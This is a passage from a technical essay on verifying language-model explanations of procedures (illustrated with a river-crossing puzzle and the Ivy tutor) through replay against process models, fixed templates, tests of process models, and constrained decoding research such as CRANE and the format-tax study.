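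The paper includes ChatGPT-4o's explanation of this step, in which shading the middle square "would allow" both 3s to remain unshaded, breaking the rule against repeated numbers. The step is valid because shading the middle square would *force* both 3s to remain unshaded, since shaded squares can't touch. If it only allowed this, the player could shade one of the 3s and there would be no contradiction, so the stated reason doesn't justify the step.

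ChatGPT-4o also made an error in a longer printed explanation. Z3 assumes that a square in the top row is shaded and derives that two touching squares in the last column must both be shaded, which is impossible. According to the explanation, the lower square "must remain unshaded", but in the next line both are shaded. The final conclusion is correct, so a monitor that read only the conclusion would miss the error, but comparing the explanation with the proof line by line would reveal it.

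The ratings are limited evidence. The paper's authors did the rating, and one pair rated the trivial steps while another rated the complex ones, so part of the gap could come from stricter raters. However, the more generous rater of trivial steps still gave lower correctness scores (3.56 on average) than the stricter rater of complex steps (4.36). Every rater's average is a multiple of 0.04, which suggests that each person scored 25 steps per prompt version, not all 275. Current models are much stronger than DeepSeek R1 and ChatGPT-4o and would probably make fewer of these errors.

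### Replaying an explanation

With a process model, software can check the steps and reasons throughout an explanation as well as its conclusion:

1. Load the process model and the learner's true position.
2. Extract every step from the text, and record whether the text recommends it or warns against it.
3. Extract every reason, and record which step it belongs to.
4. Replay the recommended steps in order. For each one, find the matching transition, test its guard condition and update the position. Try any step that the text warns against on a copy of the position, so that it doesn't affect the steps that follow.
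5. Compare each reason with the guard condition, subgoal or goal recorded for its step, and calculate whether any claim about the position is true.
6. Flag every step or reason that fails a test or has no counterpart in the process model.

Suppose our learner, after five crossings, gets this answer:

"Send a guard and a prisoner back, because the boat can't cross with fewer than two people. Don't send the guard alone, because prisoners would then outnumber the other guard. Next, send two guards west. One of them can then row back, which gets a guard to the east bank."

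Here is the result of the replay:

| Extracted claim | What the replay shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended: one guard and one prisoner go east | East: 2 guards, 2 prisoners. West: 1 guard, 1 prisoner | Valid step |
| Reason: the boat needs two people | One or two people may cross | False reason |
| Warning: one guard goes east alone | On a copy, west has 1 guard and 2 prisoners | Correct warning |
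| Reason: prisoners would outnumber the other guard | The same head count | True reason |
| Recommended: two guards go west | East: 2 prisoners. West: 3 guards, 1 prisoner | Valid step, but no reason given |
| Recommended: one guard goes east | East: 1 guard, 2 prisoners | Invalid step |
| Reason: this gets a guard to the east bank | Matches a recorded goal | Cannot justify an invalid step |

A monitor that tested only the next move would have accepted this answer. After the full replay, the software could withhold the answer or return the flags to the language model for another attempt. In a correct version, a prisoner would make the last of these crossings, since the only other legal choice is for two guards to undo the crossing before it.

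The software must also flag any claim it can't match instead of skipping it. Bruno (2026), in *Moxia*, describes the danger of skipping in a system that solves mathematics problems. The system had to calculate the probability of rolling more than 4 on a die. The language model correctly labelled the condition "greater than 4", but the calculation program had no rule for such conditions, so it counted no matching outcomes and returned 0 instead of 1/3. Bruno changed the program to give no answer when it doesn't recognise a condition.

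Replay shows that a described trace is permitted, which is what a learner asking for advice needs. When the text reports what an agent has already done, software must also compare it with the record of executed steps.

### Translating reasoning into state transitions

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, built a system that checks written reasoning in much the same way. It has no expert-written process model, so it must first extract the rules from the problem:

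1. A language model reads only the problem and lists its starting facts, assumptions, rules and goal.
2. It then reads the reasoning and translates it into a series of steps. Each step lists the earlier claims it relies on and any change to the variables.
3. Ordinary code checks the links between steps, repeats the calculations and tests any rule written as a formula.
4. A language model judges the rest, such as whether a verbal deduction follows from its premises.
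5. If anything fails, the model that wrote the reasoning receives the error and tries again, up to a set limit.

The researchers hide the reasoning during the first stage because a translator that had seen a mistake might leave out the rule that the mistake broke. But the translator can still add a false rule in the second stage, because the published prompt for that stage includes an instruction to add any further assumptions found in the reasoning. In the river puzzle, the claim that the boat needs two people could enter the list of rules this way, and a language model would then have to detect that it was false. A checker with an expert's process model wouldn't need to take rules from the text it was checking.

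These are the results with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking as both the reasoner and the checker:

| | Competition maths | Robot route planning | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without checking | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Correct with the best prompt-only method | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Correct with VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |
| Calculations checked by code | 81% | 62–71% | 3% |
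| Rules checked by code | 11% | 36–43% | 1% |

On the maths test, VeryTrace solved only two more of the 30 problems than no checking did. Its gain in route planning, measured over 300 problems, is much stronger evidence. On the problems about family relationships, the code had almost nothing to calculate, and a method that only prompted the model to question its own draft did equally well.

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the code's checks with language-model judgments. The maths score fell from 90.0 to 83.3 per cent. The route-planning score fell from 82 to 77 per cent on the largest problems but rose from 98 to 99 per cent on the smallest. The code therefore seems to help most with longer problems, although some of the differences are small.

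The scores measure final answers, so they don't show how often the checker accepted bad reasoning. In a separate test on maths word problems, the checker accepted 9.7 per cent of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4 per cent of the correct ones.

Suppose a tutor with the same error rates checked 1,000 explanations, of which 50 were wrong. It would catch about 45 of the wrong ones and miss five. It would also reject about 108 correct ones, so roughly seven in ten of its rejections would be mistakes. Learners would see far fewer errors, but the tutor would need a good way to handle rejected explanations.

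### Errors in the extraction

The replay can be exact, but it tests only the claims that a program has extracted from the text. If a language model extracts those claims, they may not match the text. For example, the model might turn "send a guard back" into "send a guard and a prisoner back" because that is the legal move. The replay would then approve an answer that the learner could easily take as advice to send the guard alone.

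*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in university students' proofs. It translates a student's writing into Lean, the proof-checking language that LEANGUARD also uses, and returns feedback in English. If the translation silently corrected a flawed argument, the student wouldn't find out about the flaw. To avoid this, LeanSide shows its interpretation of each step beside the student's words and highlights ambiguous references along with the meaning it assumed.

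LeanSide attaches an error message to any claim that fails verification. A student's correct claim could fail because it was translated badly or because no formal proof of it was found. Replay in a process model largely avoids the search for proofs, because testing a river crossing takes only a few comparisons, but it still depends on the translation.

Recovering a whole process model from text is harder still. In *Automated BPMN Model Generation from Textual Process Descriptions*, Matei and Zhenirovskyy (2026) generated prose descriptions of 387 validated business-process diagrams and had language models rebuild each diagram from its description. The average similarity to the original was above 0.75, but only about 50 diagrams, or one in eight, were nearly identical to the original. The differences could have arisen in either step. A replay checker has an easier task because it already has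 the process model and only needs to identify which of the model's transitions a sentence refers to.

Some text has no single correct extraction. Matei and Wong (2026), in *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling*, point out that an ambiguous description can produce several well-formed process models that behave differently. Their method generates models repeatedly, simulates them, and compares the results. When the results vary, it finds the wording responsible and revises it. In a test on health guidance for diabetic kidney disease, the method made the regenerated models more consistent.

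A replay checker could extract the claims several times and flag an explanation if the traces differ. *SymDiag* (2026) describes a related check that makes two independent translations of each reasoning step and treats a large disagreement as a sign of a translation problem. This helps separate mistakes in the reasoning from mistakes in the checking. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translations are correct, since both may contain the same misreading.

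*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes several checks for translations of mathematics into Lean, because "no single check establishes faithfulness". A language model compares the formal statement with the original, both directly and after translating it back into ordinary language. Other checks test the statement numerically and look for vacuous proofs, which succeed without establishing anything useful.

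An explanation can also pass a replay because the extractor found no steps or reasons in it to check. The checker should therefore flag any sentence from which the extractor drew no claim, unless the sentence is clearly harmless. The software could then catch Ivy's assurance that mapping is thorough, even though that sentence doesn't describe a step.

### Fixed templates

The strict alternative is to produce the explanation without a language model. Ordinary code can insert data from the trace into a fixed sentence template, so there is no need to extract claims afterwards.

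Bruno's *Moxia* explains solutions to mathematics problems using only the steps its software performed. In one example, seven people sit at a round table, and no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas may sit together. The language model only translates the problem into two numbers, seven people and three who must be apart. Software then seats the other four in 3! = 6 ways, which leaves four gaps. It places the remaining three in different gaps in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways and multiplies to get 144. It records each operation, and another program turns the record into prose. That program has no access to the original problem or to a language model, so it can't add a step.

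*Moxia* correctly answered 4,780 of 5,000 problems from a standard test and gave no answer to the other 220. Bruno built many of *Moxia*'s 5,741 problem types around problems from the same test, so the score doesn't show how well it would handle new kinds of problem. The explanations are only as detailed as the calculations, so if the software applies a formula in one step, the learner gets one line. Bruno defends this choice, preferring "a thin true explanation to a rich invented one".

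A template for the river puzzle might produce this for our learner: "Send one guard and one prisoner east. The east bank will then have two guards and two prisoners, and the west bank will have one of each." The numbers come straight from the process model, so the text is correct if the model, the learner's position and the template are correct.

Templates need testing as well. A developer might add "so each bank has at least as many guards as prisoners" to a template, which is true of this crossing. But if two guards then row west, leaving two prisoners and no guards on the east bank, the sentence would be false even though the crossing is legal. Bruno found comparable errors in the formal theorems that *Moxia* generates alongside its answers. When he first compiled the full set, seven theorems failed, including two false statements attached to correct answers. He repaired them before release.

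Like AskJill, a template can answer only the questions its developer planned for. To explain why the guard can't go alone, the software would need another template that reports the position after the rejected move. A tutor could use templates for the step and its recorded reason, and a language model for analogies or follow-up questions. The language model could still contradict the template, so its additions would need a replay check.

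## Whether the process model itself is right

Masks, gates and replay checks all use the process model as their standard, so they can't detect an error in it. Somebody has to compare the process model with the procedure it describes to find one.

### Permitting wrong steps and forbidding right ones

A process model is sound if the real procedure allows every trace that the model permits. It is complete if it permits every trace that the real procedure allows. If M is the set of traces the model permits and R is the set the real procedure allows, then:

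Sound: M ⊆ R

Complete: R ⊆ M

A missing condition on a transition can make a model unsound. Suppose a developer encodes the river puzzle's safety rule for the east bank but forgets to encode it for the west. After five crossings, where our learner is, this model lets a guard row back alone because the east bank would then have two guards and one prisoner. The move is unsafe because two prisoners would outnumber the one guard left on the west bank.

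The error also makes the illegal move look like a shortcut. After that move, the faulty model needs only three more crossings: two guards west, one prisoner east, and two prisoners west. The total is nine, but the puzzle really takes eleven. Software that looked for the shortest route would therefore choose the illegal move.

A model that stores a single solution has the opposite fault. Suppose the developer encodes one correct plan of eleven crossings that starts by sending one guard and one prisoner west. Every step is legal, so the model is sound, but it leaves out most of the puzzle's legal crossings. A tutor using this model would correct a learner who starts by sending two prisoners, even though two of the four shortest solutions start that way. Ivy's main state machine for the puzzle, GPPsolution, may have this fault, since it encodes a complete plan, but Dass and colleagues don't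 print the machine.

Enforcing the process model makes either error consistent. A language model working alone might recommend the lone guard to some learners and the right boatload to others. A gate that followed the shortest route through the east-only model would give every learner the illegal move, and the explanation would pass a replay check that used the same model. A consistent error is at least easier to notice, and correcting the process model fixes it for everyone.

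### A check that cannot fail

A process model can also contain a check that tests nothing. Ivy's model of analogical reasoning includes a task called MappingIsValid, described as "Ensure structural mapping succeeded." It has one true-or-false input, `okIn`, and one output, `okOut`. Its "given" field requires `okIn` to be true before the task runs, and its "makes" field is `okOut = okIn`, so the output is always true.

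MappingIsValid may only be a label for the success state of MapStructuresMechanism, which first runs a separate operation, ValidateMapping. If so, it doesn't harm the procedure, and any real test is inside ValidateMapping. But its name and description suggest a test, which could mislead a language model that has to explain it. When the learner asked about the requirements for mapping, Ivy's search ranked MappingIsValid first, with a similarity of 0.708, just ahead of the state machine itself at 0.700.

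### What it costs to write a model

Expert time has long limited the use of process models in teaching. According to earlier research cited by Dass and colleagues, tutoring programs that follow each step of a student's work once took 200 to 300 hours of expert effort per hour of instruction. Better authoring tools reduced this to between 50 and 100 hours. Building a TMK model took six to seven hours per skill, including two peer reviews, so a course with 23 skills would need about 150 hours.

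In April 2026, Dass and colleagues described a faster method, which they used to cover the whole AI course:

1. A developer gives Google's Gemini 3 the teaching material, usually a lecture transcript, and a schema that specifies the required fields.
2. Gemini drafts the Task, Method and Knowledge components. The prompt forbids content from outside the material.
3. At least two expert reviews look for steps in the wrong order, missing failure conditions and departures from the lesson.
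4. The experts turn each problem into a new prompt, and Gemini revises the draft until they are satisfied.

The researchers timed the experts' revisions for five skills. These took 1.9 hours on average, about 70 per cent less than writing a model by hand. The saving is large enough to be convincing, although the sample is small and the times for writing by hand came from developers' own logs.

All 24 drafts, including one for a chemistry skill, had the correct format. The researchers also scored drafts and revised versions from 0 to 1. Software calculated the first three measures below, and GPT-4o rated the other two by comparing each model with its transcript.

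| Measure | AI draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one method | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Method parameter types defined in the Knowledge component | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Transitions with a non-trivial condition | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Transitions that reflect real mechanisms in the subject | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Fidelity to the procedure in the lesson | 0.67 | 0.79 |

More than half the tasks in the drafts stated a goal but had no method for achieving it. Nearly every transition had a condition, but experts had to tighten many of these conditions to handle unusual cases. In the chemistry draft on naming organic compounds, some conditions failed for alkanes with no side groups, which are among the simplest compounds. A mistake in a task also usually required matching corrections in the methods and concepts that referred to it.

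The researchers also compared the texts by cosine similarity. Drafts and revised versions of the Method component scored 0.91, even though the revisions added transitions and made conditions stricter. This measure is poorly suited to finding logical errors because, for example, deleting the west bank from the puzzle's safety rule would change only a few characters.

When Gemini redrafted nine models from the same inputs, the results were almost identical. This makes the method predictable, but a second draft will probably repeat the mistakes in the first.

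### State machines generated from text

Software engineers have measured more directly what language models leave out when they turn a description into a state machine. *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) used eight exercises from an undergraduate course, such as a dishwasher and a chess clock, and compared each generated machine with an expert's solution. Precision is the share of generated elements that are correct, recall is the share of the expert's elements that the language model generated, and the F1 score combines the two.

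With a single prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.90 for states and 0.75 for transitions, but only 0.56 for guard conditions. GPT-4o scored 0.80, 0.57 and 0.23. GPT-4o found only half of the composite states, which are states that contain smaller state machines. Claude found 83 per cent of the composite states but added many that the experts hadn't used.

Abdelrahman Ibrahim, Miller and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *LLM-Based Automated State Machine Generation and Assessment* with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a similar set of nine exercises. They added a second prompt telling Claude to review its own machine for six common errors, including missing guard conditions. Two people graded each result independently, then resolved their disagreements.

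| Recall | One prompt | With a review prompt |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Transitions | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Composite states | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Guard conditions | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Actions | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The overall F1 score rose from 0.775 with one prompt to 0.898 with the review version. The one-prompt figures cover only seven of the exercises, but the review version scored 0.896 on those seven, so the extra exercises don't explain the gain. Composite states were no longer a serious problem, but the machines were still missing about one in five guard conditions.

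Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap is "one of coverage rather than correctness", because Claude rarely added anything false. That is true of the list of elements, but omissions can make the machine behave incorrectly even when it contains nothing false, as with the east-only model of the river puzzle. Leaving out a transition makes a machine reject a correct step, and leaving out a guard condition can make it allow a wrong one.

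Correct conditions can also end up in the wrong place in a process model. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took 80 state machines from open-source device software and had language models rebuild them from written requirements. About 96 per cent of the diagrams from the five large models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were in a valid format. But no model recovered more than 76 per cent of the states or 69 per cent of the transitions.

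The researchers examined 50 failures on these and related coding tasks and found a misplaced condition in 32 per cent. In one case, a device whose connection timer had expired was supposed to reset if this was its first connection and otherwise log a warning. The generated machine moved to the disconnected state before checking whether this was the first connection. These scores may be slightly too low, since a different design can behave identically, and newer models may do better.

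Experts are still needed, even when language models grade the results. Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the machines against the expert solutions. The models' agreement with the human grades was between 0.59 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models were usually too strict, and often gave no credit where people had given half.

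### Why a correct model cannot diagnose a mistake

Even a sound and complete model describes only the procedure, not what a learner believes about it. Suppose our learner proposes sending a guard back alone. The model can identify the failed condition, the safety of the west bank. But the learner may think the rule applies only to the bank where the boat lands, may have miscounted the people on the west bank, or may not know that two people can row back together. Each mistake produces the same illegal step but calls for different help.

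In June 2026, Jin and colleagues added a second model to Ivy, a Pedagogical Model that records misconceptions. For each wrong answer to a quiz question, an instructor records the type of error, the part of the TMK model it concerns, the belief that probably led to it and suitable feedback. When a learner answers, Ivy searches for the most similar record, and a language model checks whether it fits. If it does, Ivy writes its feedback from the record and the related TMK entries. If no record is similar enough, Ivy uses the TMK model alone.

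The test covered nine questions on three skills. Raters scored feedback on all 38 answer options from 0 to 2:

| Quality of the feedback | TMK model only | With misstep records |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.42 | 1.58 |
| Addresses the specific misconception | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Gives a clear next step | 0.47 | 1.32 |
| Helps the learner apply the skill elsewhere | 0.55 | 1.32 |
| Suits the type of error | 0.71 | 1.42 |

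The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the other differences are too large for that. When Ivy had only the correct procedure to work from, it tended to explain that procedure again without helping the learner move on.

The comparison doesn't show that Ivy can diagnose mistakes by itself. The instructors' answer key already contained a reason why a learner might choose each wrong option, and only the new version received these reasons. Jin and colleagues report that Ivy found a record and assigned an error type for every option, but not how often the type was right. Only 22 of the 38 options were wrong, so Ivy apparently also assigned error types to the 16 correct ones.

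The misstep records also need checking. Each contains an instructor's guess about what learners believe, and the study included no learners who could confirm it. Instructors also have to write a record for every wrong option, which adds to their work. The method doesn't yet cover open-ended answers.

### Tests of internal consistency

Some tests examine a process model without reference to the real procedure, while others compare it with outside evidence. Three faulty models of the river puzzle illustrate the difference: the east-only model, the model with one stored solution, and a model that follows the Georgia Tech instructor's wording of the rule, which makes no exception for a bank without guards.

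| Test | East bank only | One stored solution | Instructor's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file has the required format | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No guard condition contradicts itself | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The goal is reachable, with no dead ends | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| Rejects a lone guard at our learner's position | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Accepts two prisoners as the first boatload | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |
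| Accepts a real solution that opens with two prisoners | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| Never leaves guards outnumbered on either bank | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |

The first three rows test internal consistency. A program tests whether the goal is reachable by exploring every permitted step from the start. This search shows that the instructor's wording makes the puzzle impossible. It can also reveal naming faults. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) describes a language model that created two names, "tile-clear" and "tile-free", for the same fact. If one step makes a tile "free" and the next requires it to be "clear", the procedure can't continue.

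A dead end is a state from which no successful end is reachable. The correct river model has none, because a learner can always undo a legal crossing. Many procedures have deliberate dead ends, such as Ivy's failure states, so the test has to ignore those.

A solver can look for states where two guard conditions conflict or none applies, for conditions that are never true, which make a transition useless, and for conditions that are always true. For example, a search for a run in which MappingIsValid returns "false" would show that none exists. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a related check on whether each step's preconditions follow from the steps before it, assuming that the language model carries out each step correctly.

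A process model can pass all these tests and still describe the wrong procedure. Garg, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Structured Plan Representation of Procedures with LLMs*, give the example of a generated plan for a corn casserole. The plan runs in order from start to finish, but its mixing step omits the crackers, egg, butter and pepper. Their own system converts standard operating procedures into graphs. A planning program tests whether the end is reachable, and a language model compares the graph with the written procedure to find omissions. Only the comparison could catch the missing ingredients, and it depends on the language model's judgment.

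### Tests against the real procedure

A unit test for a process model consists of a position, a step and the verdict an expert expects. In the table, one test of a forbidden step and one of a permitted step are enough to catch all three faulty models. Dass and colleagues listed unit tests as future work in their first paper on Ivy's structured models, but their later study of AI-assisted drafting doesn't report any.

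A model can pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose the developer repairs the east-only model by adding a rule that a guard may never row alone. The repaired model would pass both unit tests, but it would forbid a guard from returning alone on the second crossing, which is legal if one guard and one prisoner went over first.

*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) measured how often such repairs go wrong. It used 12 planning models that earlier researchers had damaged by adding or removing conditions and effects. Each model came with test plans, some that should work and some that should fail at a particular step. A conventional program looked for the smallest set of changes that satisfied every test. Its repairs always passed, but its F1 score for finding the true corrections was only 0.49.

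The best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87 without seeing the tests, because it could use the names of actions and facts to infer what the author meant. However, its repairs satisfied only 82 per cent of the tests. A sensible combination would have a language model suggest repairs and software reject any that fail a test.

A solver can go beyond individual tests and prove that no permitted trace breaks a stated rule, such as the safety rule in the last row of the table. But the proof is useful only if the rule is right, and a developer who forgot the west bank in the model could easily forget it in the rule too. Anand and colleagues' MANTRA reduces this risk by having a solver compare two separately written descriptions.

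If a trusted reference model exists, software can test plans in both directions. *SPAR* does this for drone procedures, because, as *SPAR* (2025) points out, a plan that works in a generated model may not work in the real setting. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, combine the two results into one score:

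score = ½ × (share of reference plans that work in the generated model + share of generated plans that work in the reference model)

Suppose the test uses each river model's shortest plans. The east-only model accepts all four real solutions, but none of its own nine-crossing plans is legal, so it scores ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. The model with one stored solution accepts one of the four real solutions, and its own plan is legal, so it scores ½ × (¼ + 1) = 0.625. The two shares are more useful than their average because they show whether the model is too permissive or too strict. Oswald and colleagues also returned failed plans and other automatic feedback to GPT-5 mini, which then produced a correct model at least once for every procedure they tested.

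Most real procedures have no reference model, but many have records of past cases. If a model rejects a case that experts consider correct, either the model is too strict or the experts made an exception. Schabert and Peters used records of agents' steps in this way to help correct faults in their written procedures.

Questions about the teaching material can reveal similar gaps. Elshabrawy and colleagues generated 690 questions and answers on the 23 skills in the AI course and had a language model check whether the TMK models supported each answer. When they generated questions mainly from the TMK models, 96.5 per cent of the answers had full support. That doesn't show that the TMK models are right, because a faulty model would also support the faulty answers generated from it. The unsupported answers drawn from lecture transcripts may be more informative, since some could include steps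 or reasons missing from the TMK models.

Records of successful cases can't show that a model is too permissive, because a model with no guard conditions would accept all of them. To find a missing condition, someone who knows the procedure has to supply examples of what it forbids.

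## What constraints cost in freedom and accuracy

Researchers use "expressiveness" to mean both the range of rules a developer can state in a constraint language and a language model's ability, under a constraint, to write the text a task requires, including the reasoning steps that lead to an answer. The two can conflict, because a developer who can state more rules can also forbid more text.

### What each constraint language can state

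| Constraint language | A rule it can state | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Regular language | Crossings alternate between west and east, starting and ending with west | One table lookup per token |
| Context-free language | Every subtask closes before the task that contains it, at any depth | A stack as well as a table. General parsers can take time proportional to the cube of the text's length, but most practical grammars need far less |
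| State machine with data guards | Pay a claim only if it is within the policy's limit | One test of each condition, plus the time to fetch the data |
| Temporal logic on finite traces | Don't cancel a booking until someone has checked for flown flights | The same as a regular language, after a conversion that can be very large |

Context-free languages include all the regular ones and add unlimited nesting, but they can't express every rule about a text. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, had models write files in TOML, a format for software settings in which no key may have two conflicting definitions. Their grammar covered all of TOML's syntax but not this rule. Without a mask, Qwen-2.5-32B made errors in 102 of 1,000 files, 66 of them conflicting keys. With the mask, 6.6 per cent of its files were still invalid.

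State machines with data guards can express such a rule because they can store the keys used so far, but this makes them harder to analyse. Software can easily test a guard condition on the current values. Dang and colleagues explain that a mask also depends on whether a valid ending exists, which may be impossible to determine. A machine with two whole-number variables of unlimited size can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can always determine whether it will reach its success state. A step gate avoids this problem by testing only the next step, but it may let an agent take a step after which no valid ending is possible.

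Temporal logic builds rules from operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". The rule in the table is "(not cancel) until check", which also requires the check to happen at some point. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) points out that on finite traces such formulas cover only some of the regular languages, so they can express less than regular expressions. For example, if step names leave out the direction, no formula can require an odd number of crossings, although a two-state automaton can.

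Temporal logic lets a developer write a rule in one line instead of drawing a state machine. In the worst case, a formula of length n needs a nondeterministic automaton with about 2ⁿ states, or a deterministic one with about 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5, that is 32 states for the nondeterministic automaton and more than four billion for the deterministic one. *DeepDFA* (2026) notes that the deterministic automaton is often quite small in practice.

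Software can use the finished automaton as a mask, removing every continuation that would break the rule. *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) does this while keeping several candidate texts in progress, then ranks the remaining continuations by the model's probabilities and the structure of the automaton.

### How much choice a mask leaves

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures the freedom that a mask leaves by counting the permitted tokens at each step:

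free bits = Σ log₂ |Mₜ|

Here Mₜ is the set of tokens that the mask permits at step t. A fixed string has zero free bits, because the mask permits only one token at each step. Two permitted tokens give one bit, and a full vocabulary of 262,000 tokens gives about 18.

After five crossings, our learner has two legal moves. If each has a one-token label, the field for the recommended step has one bit of freedom, while an unrestricted 40-token reason has about 720. This count includes absurd tokens as well as sensible ones, so most of those bits are useless to a tutor. But the comparison shows that a mask can completely control which step an explanation recommends while removing almost none of the model's freedom in the text as a whole.

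A model uses the text it has written as working memory as well as explanation, so a mask that removes only "unnecessary" words can make the answer worse. Counting permitted tokens doesn't show how the model uses its freedom to choose words.

### The CRANE argument

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, give a mathematical version of this concern. Their example is a yes-or-no question about a network of one-way links: can you get from point s to point t? The argument runs as follows:

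1. A grammar that permits only "yes" or "no" makes the model answer in a single token.
2. A transformer, the standard design for language models, has a fixed number of layers. Earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can reproduce its computation of one token. Each gate in such a circuit outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1.
3. Under this grammar, the model can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that such circuits can solve at a reasonable size.
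4. The route question is among the hardest problems in a class called NL, which contains problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it may guess.
5. Complexity theorists believe that some problems in NL are outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer can answer the route question correctly for networks of every size under this grammar.
6. If a transformer may write intermediate tokens, it can simulate one step of an ordinary computation with each. Some transformer can then solve the route question.

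Reachability matters in explanations of procedures because a learner who asks "Can I still finish from here?" is asking whether the process model has a path from the current state to a success state.

The argument doesn't show that a model would fail on our river puzzle, because the puzzle has only 16 reachable arrangements and a model could memorise the answers. The result concerns networks of unlimited size and covers only grammars with a finite set of outputs. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether it extends to grammars with infinitely many outputs. Step 6 shows only that a suitable transformer exists, not that training will produce it.

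A single line labelled "Reason" would not remove the theoretical limit for large procedures. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), models stay within TC⁰ if the number of intermediate tokens grows only logarithmically with the input's length. If it grows polynomially, they can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

A transformer may need to write out steps even to follow a finite-state machine. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that recognising all regular languages requires the power of the complexity class NC¹, which theorists also believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, there are state machines that a transformer can't follow over long inputs without writing out intermediate steps, although software can follow them with one table lookup per step.

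### Leaving room to reason

Banerjee and colleagues' remedy is to add a reasoning part, R, to the original grammar, G:

output → R G

The model can use R to work out the answer, and the mask ensures that the final part belongs to G. In the practical version, also called CRANE, the model writes freely until it produces an opening marker. Software then applies the mask until the closing marker, when the model can write freely again. *SEVerA* (2026) preserves the same reasoning ability by never masking the model's generation.

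The researchers tested CRANE in 2025 on school maths problems with variables in place of numbers, so each answer was a formula. These are the percentages of correct formulas for four of the nine models:

| Model | Answer only, no mask | Answer only, masked | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
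| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

CRANE beat unmasked reasoning for all nine models, by 2 to 10 points. When the models gave only an answer, the mask improved accuracy for seven of them, made no difference for one, and lowered it by one point for the other. Masked answers were less accurate than unmasked reasoning mainly because the models hadn't written out their working.

The researchers also had three models translate arguments into formal logic. The ordinary mask, which here permitted reasoning in comments, beat unmasked reasoning for all three. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32 per cent without a mask, 39 per cent with the ordinary mask and 46 per cent with CRANE. These models are small and old by current standards, so the gains may differ for newer ones.

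CRANE depends on the mask starting at the right moment. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method that starts the mask after a trigger token. When an opening brace could trigger it, the mask sometimes cut the reasoning short, and accuracy on school maths was more than 30 per cent lower than with a later trigger. Starting the mask only when the model was about to end its text solved the problem.

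### The cost of asking for a format

Most applications let a model reason but require it to write its reasoning and answer in a format such as JSON. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) examined whether the loss of accuracy comes from requesting the format or from the mask that enforces it. The study tested ten models, six with downloadable weights and four available only through their developers' services, on competition maths, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

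The crucial comparison used the same prompt with and without a mask. These are the averages for the six downloadable models on the reasoning tasks:

| What the model had | Correct answers | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| No format request | 61.5% | – |
| A format request | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| A format request and a mask | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for the format in the prompt. Lee and colleagues compared 72 combinations of model, task and format, and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect was already present with the prompt alone. By their main estimate, the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the mask lowered it by another 1.6.

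One reason may be that models write less when they have to use a format. About 71 per cent of the structured answers were shorter than the same model's free answers. Models were most likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one when the format made their text much shorter or much longer. This fits the CRANE argument, although this correlation doesn't prove that the change in length caused the errors.

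Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy from the format request, and on average they did slightly better with a format than without one. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points from the request alone. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but these results show that a format request doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

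GPT-5.4 nano also shows the clearest harm from a mask. Its maths score fell by 59 points with an XML mask because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." This did not happen with a JSON mask, and GPT-5 nano did well with the same XML prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 nano's training covered JSON output but not other formats. These differences are a reason to test each model with the format it will use.

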